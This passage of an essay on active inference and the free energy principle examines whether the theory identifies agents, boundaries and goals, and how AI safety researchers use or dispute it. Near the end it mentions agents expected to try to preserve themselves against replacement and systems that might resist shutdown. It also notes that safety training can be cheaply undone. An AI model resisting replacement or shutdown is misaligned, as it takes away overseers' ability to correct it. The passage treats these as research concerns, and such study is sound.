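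*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), a comment on that critique, acknowledges an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most probable state moves. It also says the critics misread how surprise relates to free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum. The friendly exchange has made the assumptions clearer, but each clarification has also narrowed the set of systems to which the principle applies, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it covers every "thing".

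### The Watt governor

A principle with narrow conditions might at least exclude things that are obviously not agents. The Watt governor is a good test case. It regulates a steam engine's speed with two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. If the engine slows too much, the arms drop and open the valve.

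Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that one can describe an engine with a Watt governor as performing active inference. They took this as a reason to ask what the description adds, since engineers already understand how governors work. Bruineberg and colleagues use the same result against a possible defence of Friston blankets, that only blankets around systems that minimise free energy matter. If governors are among those systems, the defence doesn't single out living or thinking things.

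Supporters have narrower criteria, but not all of them exclude the governor. One is that the system be a strange particle, whose actions affect its internal states only through its senses. We can treat the speed of the spindle as the governor's sensory state, the angle of the arms as its internal state, the valve as its active state, and the engine and its load as external. The valve then affects the arms only by changing the engine's speed, which changes the spindle's speed. The governor is also large enough for random fluctuations to average out. So on this labelling it seems to qualify as strange, and an observer could say that it appears to infer what it is doing. Someone who treated the arms and the valve as a single rigid part would get a different answer, so the result again depends on who draws the diagram.

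Adaptive active inference does exclude the governor, because the governor responds to the present speed and never compares the results of several actions. Seth and colleagues similarly distinguish between being a model and having one. For them, a governor is a model of its engine only to an outside observer, whereas a brain that uses a generative model to predict its sensory input has a model. They add that the difference is one of degree. They suggest that we have grounds for saying a system has a model when that hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions.

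This criterion is sensible, and some research already comes close to meeting it, such as the 2019 study that compared models of how people decide where to look. But the support for such a hypothesis comes from measurements of brains and behaviour. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same point about active inference in general, arguing that researchers build and test these models without needing Friston blankets and that the models could compete with reinforcement learning on their results alone.

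### Putting the organism first

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, keep Markov blankets and active inference as tools but deny that these tools explain agency. A system has closure, in their sense, if it produces and repairs the structures that keep it going, as a cell does with its membrane and enzymes. They argue for "closure before inference", meaning that we must identify such a system before it makes sense to draw a blanket around parts of it or describe it as making inferences. Keisuke Suzuki, Katsunori Miyahara and Kengo Miyazono had raised a related objection in their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that living things make their own boundaries, whereas active inference takes the boundary as given.

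For López-Díaz and Gershenson, closure makes a system autonomous, but an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures, using an internal organisation that it maintains itself. The governor lacks closure, because engineers built it, chose the speed it should keep, and repair it when it breaks. Some laboratory-made chemical vesicles can grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count them as agents either, because nothing suggests that they anticipate anything.

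They propose a two-part test for anticipation. The first part is whether measuring a system's internal variables improves predictions of how well it will survive, beyond what its surroundings and immediate reactions already predict. The second is whether disrupting those variables makes its actions worse at keeping it alive than a control disruption that causes the same general damage. They require both because a variable might predict survival without affecting it, or might affect it through ordinary feedback. In *Physarum*, a slime mould that coordinates its movements without a nervous system, one could disturb the rhythmic changes in calcium inside the cell and see whether it still moves adaptively when the chemical gradients around it are unchanged.

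This is so far a research programme, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their measures preliminary and present their classifications of slime moulds, vesicles and nervous systems as expectations. Their criterion does exclude the governor, but for a reason unrelated to free energy. It also excludes present-day AI systems, however skilled, because they do not maintain themselves or produce the standards by which they succeed or fail. That may be right for a theory of biological agency, but a machine that pursued a goal over many steps and worked around obstacles would be an agent in an ordinary sense, even if it could not repair itself.

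## How AI safety researchers use and dispute the account

AI safety researchers worry that an AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended, which could be dangerous even if the system does not repair itself. They therefore want to know whether a given system has goals and what they are. Active inference offers a possible answer to both questions because it locates goals in one part of a system's model of the world.

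### A theory of agency

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group at Charles University. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit told Daniel Filan that researchers would have a better chance of aligning AI if they had something like a "physics of intelligent systems". Kulveit sees active inference as an unfinished attempt at such a physics, comparable to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, and suspects that its most ambitious versions claim too much.

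In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) apply the theory to large language models. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model only learns to predict what comes next in a text, and its predictions do not change that text. After release, its output affects the world, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. But this feedback is slow, whereas a person who moves a hand sees it move at once.

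An earlier post by Kulveit and a co-author, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), predicts what will happen as the loop gets faster and carries more information. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula, and people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs. The next model trains on that text, which strengthens whatever computation produces the explanation. The models have reduced their prediction errors partly by changing the text they have to predict, although nobody gave them that goal. Kulveit concludes that a pure predictor is unstable and will become more like an agent as the loop closes.

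Filan objects that the loop is already closed, since a language model reads each word it produces before choosing the next. Kulveit largely agrees but replies that this happens only while the model is running, and that most of its training contains no such loop. Many language models now work as agents that use tools and read the results. This fits Kulveit's prediction but is weak evidence for it, because developers deliberately trained them to do this. A model that became more agent-like through feedback alone would be better evidence.

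Kulveit also needs to explain where goals come from, since a system that only minimised prediction error would look for predictable surroundings rather than food. Kulveit attributes goals to what the literature calls fixed priors. For example, an animal cannot revise its expectation of a normal body temperature, so it has to act when it gets cold. Over a lifetime, a person learns other beliefs that serve this one, such as "I will be wearing a jacket outside", and these work like goals. A language model that has completed only its first stage of training has no equivalent, but later training gives it something similar, a belief about what a helpful assistant would say.

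Filan points out that anyone can undo a large model's safety training for under $100, which makes it hard to see that training as establishing anything fundamental. Kulveit accepts that safety training is shallower than an animal's fixed priors, because an animal builds its whole model of the world around those priors, whereas developers add a language model's priors afterwards. This is some reason to expect a language model's goals to be less stable than an animal's, but it does not show what those goals are.

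Steven Byrnes (2023), a safety researcher who also studies the brain, rejects the whole approach in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts sensory input and learns from its errors, but objects to the free energy principle as a theory of the whole brain. Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology, but says the same of Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities. Physicists who avoid Noether's theorem keep having to rederive it, whereas every concrete claim Byrnes has seen about how the brain works was easier to explain without the free energy principle.

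Byrnes illustrates this with a quiz about a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room gets cold. What happens if its spring sticks a little? What if two thermostats share one heater, which runs only when both call for heat, or when either does? What if the heater can start only once an hour? These questions are easy for someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller. A sticky spring makes the temperature swing more widely. Two thermostats keep the room near the lower setting if both must call for heat, and near the higher setting if either can turn the heater on. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature, and acting to make the prediction true, would probably have to go back to thinking of it as a feedback controller to answer.

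Byrnes distinguishes a thermostat's implicit prediction from the explicit predictions of a weather-forecasting computer, which is designed to produce a signal now that matches a later one. He thinks that blurring this distinction hides what is special about the cortex, which can build detailed models and consult them to plan.

Byrnes also argues that correcting a belief and choosing an action need different learning algorithms. If you expect a ball to bounce and it doesn't, you see what you should have predicted. If you lose a game of chess, you aren't shown which move you should have made, so you have to learn by trial and error. One equation can cover both kinds of learning, but it doesn't follow that the brain does both in the same way.

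Kulveit thinks the brain could use much of the same machinery for perception and action. To pick up a cup, the brain predicts that it will be holding the cup and then fills in what each muscle should do, much as it fills in what each light receptor in the eye should register. Filan asks why the brain would not just look at a picture of a hand holding a cup, which would also make the prediction come true. Kulveit answers that a still picture rarely fits everything else a person senses, and that people fall for better illusions. When an experimenter touches a rubber hand and a person's hidden real hand at the same time, the person starts to treat the rubber hand as their own.

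Kulveit expects a brain built like this to be prone to wishful thinking, and suggests that this explains many known biases. Byrnes thinks people are fairly free of wishful thinking because the brain updates beliefs and desires in different ways. For example, he doesn't keep opening his wallet in the hope of finding a wad of cash. The biases do not show which view is right, since two separate systems that influence each other could also produce some wishful thinking.

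Roman Leventov (2023) defends the principle's generality in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. Leventov argues that safety researchers need descriptions that fit any AI design, such as "goals are just beliefs about the future", because nobody knows what design the first human-level AI will have and a concept such as reward may not apply to it. Leventov adds that control theory is a very incomplete guide to systems that people train rather than engineer.

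This fairly limits what the thermostat quiz can show, since we already understand thermostats. But a general vocabulary still has to help someone predict something. Leventov's main example is the experiment with neurons playing Pong, and Leventov concedes that we should be able to make sense of even that result without the principle.

Leventov makes two larger concessions. The first is that the free energy principle alone is not a theory of agency, because it covers only beliefs about the present. Leventov counts active inference as a theory of agency, but one inspired by the principle rather than derived from it. The second is that active inference in its current form is "already doomed" as a general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent probability distribution. Leventov thinks most thinking systems cannot do this, but still expects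 active inference to be useful, as Newton's mechanics is.

In the comments on his post, Byrnes asked for an example of something that maintains itself but is not an active inference agent. Leventov did not offer the thermostat. He agreed that calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful, but not that it is incorrect. The definition therefore has the same trouble with thermostats as with the Watt governor. Byrnes would be interested in a definition that counted people as agents but not rocks or flames, unless people could state it just as easily without the free energy principle.

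### Finding an agent's boundary

Safety researchers also want to know where an agent's boundary lies, so that an AI system could learn to leave other agents alone. In *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, AI safety researcher Demski wishes for a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary".

Having a Markov blanket is not enough to distinguish agents from other things, because a rock has one too. One suggested remedy is to count something as an agent only if a moderate amount of information crosses its blanket. A lower limit would exclude rocks, which exchange little information with their surroundings, and an upper limit would exclude random noise. But someone would have to set the limits, and a thermostat might well fall between them. The test also assumes that we have already found the blanket.

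*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that we often can't find an agent by looking for its Markov blanket. A model might have one variable for each place at each moment, and include a mouse that comes to a fork and turns left if it smells cheese there. A blanket in this model is a fixed set of variables. If the region inside the blanket includes the left-hand tunnel one second later, it contains empty air whenever the mouse turns right. If the region leaves the tunnel out, it misses the mouse whenever the mouse turns left. Finding out which way the mouse went does not help, because the blanket depends on the model's probabilities and not on what happened. We could instead give the model a variable that follows the mouse, but then we would have found the agent before looking for its blanket.

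In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any quantity that depends on the state of the world, not just a set of variables at fixed places. The temperature and light at the mouse's skin would qualify, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted the correction, but pointed out that it creates a problem for researchers such as Andrew Critch, who want a boundary that separates an agent's inputs from its outputs. It is hard to say what causes what when the variables have no fixed place in a causal diagram.

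Wentworth's version allows a moving animal to have a Markov blanket, but defining a variable such as "the temperature at the mouse's skin" requires already being able to tell mouse skin from everything else. Kiefer and Hohwy accept much the same limit for organisms.

### Reading goals from behaviour

Even when we know exactly where an agent is, its choices may not reveal what it wants. The earlier agent preferred warmth by 0.9 to 0.1, but it chose the warmer place A over place B only 44% of the time because its senses failed in A. Two other agents, both with perfect senses in both places, would make the same choices. One slightly prefers cold, giving warmth a probability of 0.47. The other has the original preference for warmth but mistakenly believes A is warm only 40% of the time, when it is actually warm 80% of the time.

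To tell the goals apart, we could offer each agent a new choice between a room it knows is always warm and one it knows is always cold, with working senses in both. The risk of the warm room is ln(1/w), where w is the agent's preference for warmth, so exp(−G) is w for the warm room and 1 − w for the cold one. The agent therefore chooses the warm room with probability w.

| Explanation | Preference for warmth | Chooses A over B | Chooses warm room over cold room |
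|---|---|---|---|
| Senses fail in A | 0.9 | 44% | 90% |
| Believes A is usually cold | 0.9 | 44% | 90% |
| Slightly prefers cold | 0.47 | 44% | 47% |

The first two agents still look alike, and they differ only in their beliefs and senses. If we repaired the first agent's senses in A and it knew about the repair, it would start going there 61% of the time, while the second would not change until it learned how warm A really was.

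This test works because we assumed we knew how the agent turns scores into choices. An agent that chooses the warm room 75% of the time may prefer warmth by 0.75 to 0.25, or it may prefer warmth by 0.9 to 0.1 and give expected free energy half as much weight when it chooses.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, has the same problem. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, an agent's choices alone do not determine its rewards and beliefs. The paper cites a 2021 proof that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards, apart from a constant. If the goal is not what researchers are trying to find out, they can sometimes assume it and infer the beliefs instead. For example, professional tennis players presumably want to win, so where they serve shows how they think direction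 affects their chances.

In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) infer an active inference agent's preferences from the behaviour of experts. This is reasonable if we know what the experts were trying to do and that they were good at it, but we often know neither about an unfamiliar AI system. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the problem is worse for agents that do not discount future rewards at a constant rate. In general, such an agent's behaviour does not reveal enough about its preferences to determine what it ought to do.

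No study seems to have fitted active inference preferences to a language model yet. The nearest work, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), uses an ordinary utility function. The researchers gave language models 24 personas with different priorities and had them play three games in which self-interest conflicts with the common good. From the models' choices, they estimated how much each persona cared about its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. They also estimated how each persona's decisions might fall short of its preferences, for example by failing to plan ahead or choosing inconsistently.

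Models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Preferences from 15 standard tests, which mostly measure one concern at a time, did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. These results suggest that researchers can learn something stable about a language model's preferences from its behaviour, but need to observe it when its goals conflict. They do not show that the model contains a utility function or a distribution of preferred outcomes.

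Researchers in computational psychiatry build simulated agents that reproduce a patient's symptoms and ask which parameters explain them. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose using active inference to diagnose AI systems in the same way, including systems not designed around it. They measure agency by "empowerment", roughly how much an agent's actions can affect what it expects to observe, and use it to distinguish simulated maze agents with zero, intermediate and high agency.

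They have not shown that this works for a language model. Empowerment also measures how much an agent can do rather than what it wants. Wilson and colleagues write that when an active inference agent behaves unexpectedly, the cause must be mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model. These are much the same explanations we could not tell apart in the warm and cold example.

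Direct evidence about a system's internal workings would help identify its preferences. Researchers can read the preferences of a simulated active inference agent because a programmer specified them. In a language model, researchers would first have to find internal variables that seem to encode preferences, then change them and check whether the model's choices change as predicted.

### Designs for safer systems

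Another way round the problem is to build systems whose goals are explicit from the start. Da Costa and colleagues call active inference "a recipe for safe algorithmic decision-making". A user can write the agent's goals into its model, and any difference in behaviour between agents then comes from a difference in their models.

But their equivalence result applies to dangerous reinforcement learners as well as safe ones, so any safety would have to come from using a model that people understand. They acknowledge that active inference does not specify what kind of model highly intelligent behaviour requires.

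Most active inference agents store their beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) considers these tables no more transparent than the weights of a neural network once the environment is complex. Wen proposes that a language model should write the beliefs and preferences in plain English instead, with the two kept separate. For example, an agent might believe that rotating a pattern preserves its structure, and prefer simple solutions that pass every test. Many such agents would form a hierarchy in which preferences pass down from human values at the top, and an agent's errors could not spread without approval from a higher level.

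Wen describes the work as conceptual. The planned experiments use the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, and would measure how well the agents respond to human correction, whether they drift from their original constraints, and how readable their reasoning is. Wen acknowledges that reasoning in language may require too much computation, and that readable text may not reveal how a language model works. Wen also expects some agents to try to preserve themselves, and wants researchers to watch for survival strategies among agents due for replacement.

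The main difficulty is with readability, because a preference written in English guides the system only if the language model acts on it. Abels and colleagues provide some evidence here, since their personas were also written descriptions of priorities. The preferences they inferred broadly matched the descriptions, but differed from them in ways that varied between models and games. A written preference is therefore useful evidence about what a language model will do, but developers would still have to check the model's behaviour.

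A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested a different design, in which developers would record which actions people take in some area of work and what results they get, then train an agent to reproduce both. They could then ask for slightly better results while keeping the mix of actions the same, so that an agent told to end hunger would not do anything drastic. Byrnes replied that many human actions, such as deciding what to think about, are invisible to an observer, and that an AI system that invents something new has to go beyond the records.

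Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, question whether designers should think in terms of agents at all. Both work at the Active Inference Institute, but they argue that words such as "beliefs" and "preferences" encourage people to mistake a description of a system for the mechanism inside it. They would rather describe a language model in terms of the mathematical operations that transform its inputs. Their warning is useful, but a developer who stopped calling a system an agent would still need to know whether it would resist shutdown.

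They also warn that active inference may need more computing power than reinforcement learning, which can learn what to do without representing beliefs and preferences separately. The extra computation might be justified if it made systems safer. Wen calls for directly comparing the language-based design with reinforcement learning on the same safety measures, which would show whether it does.
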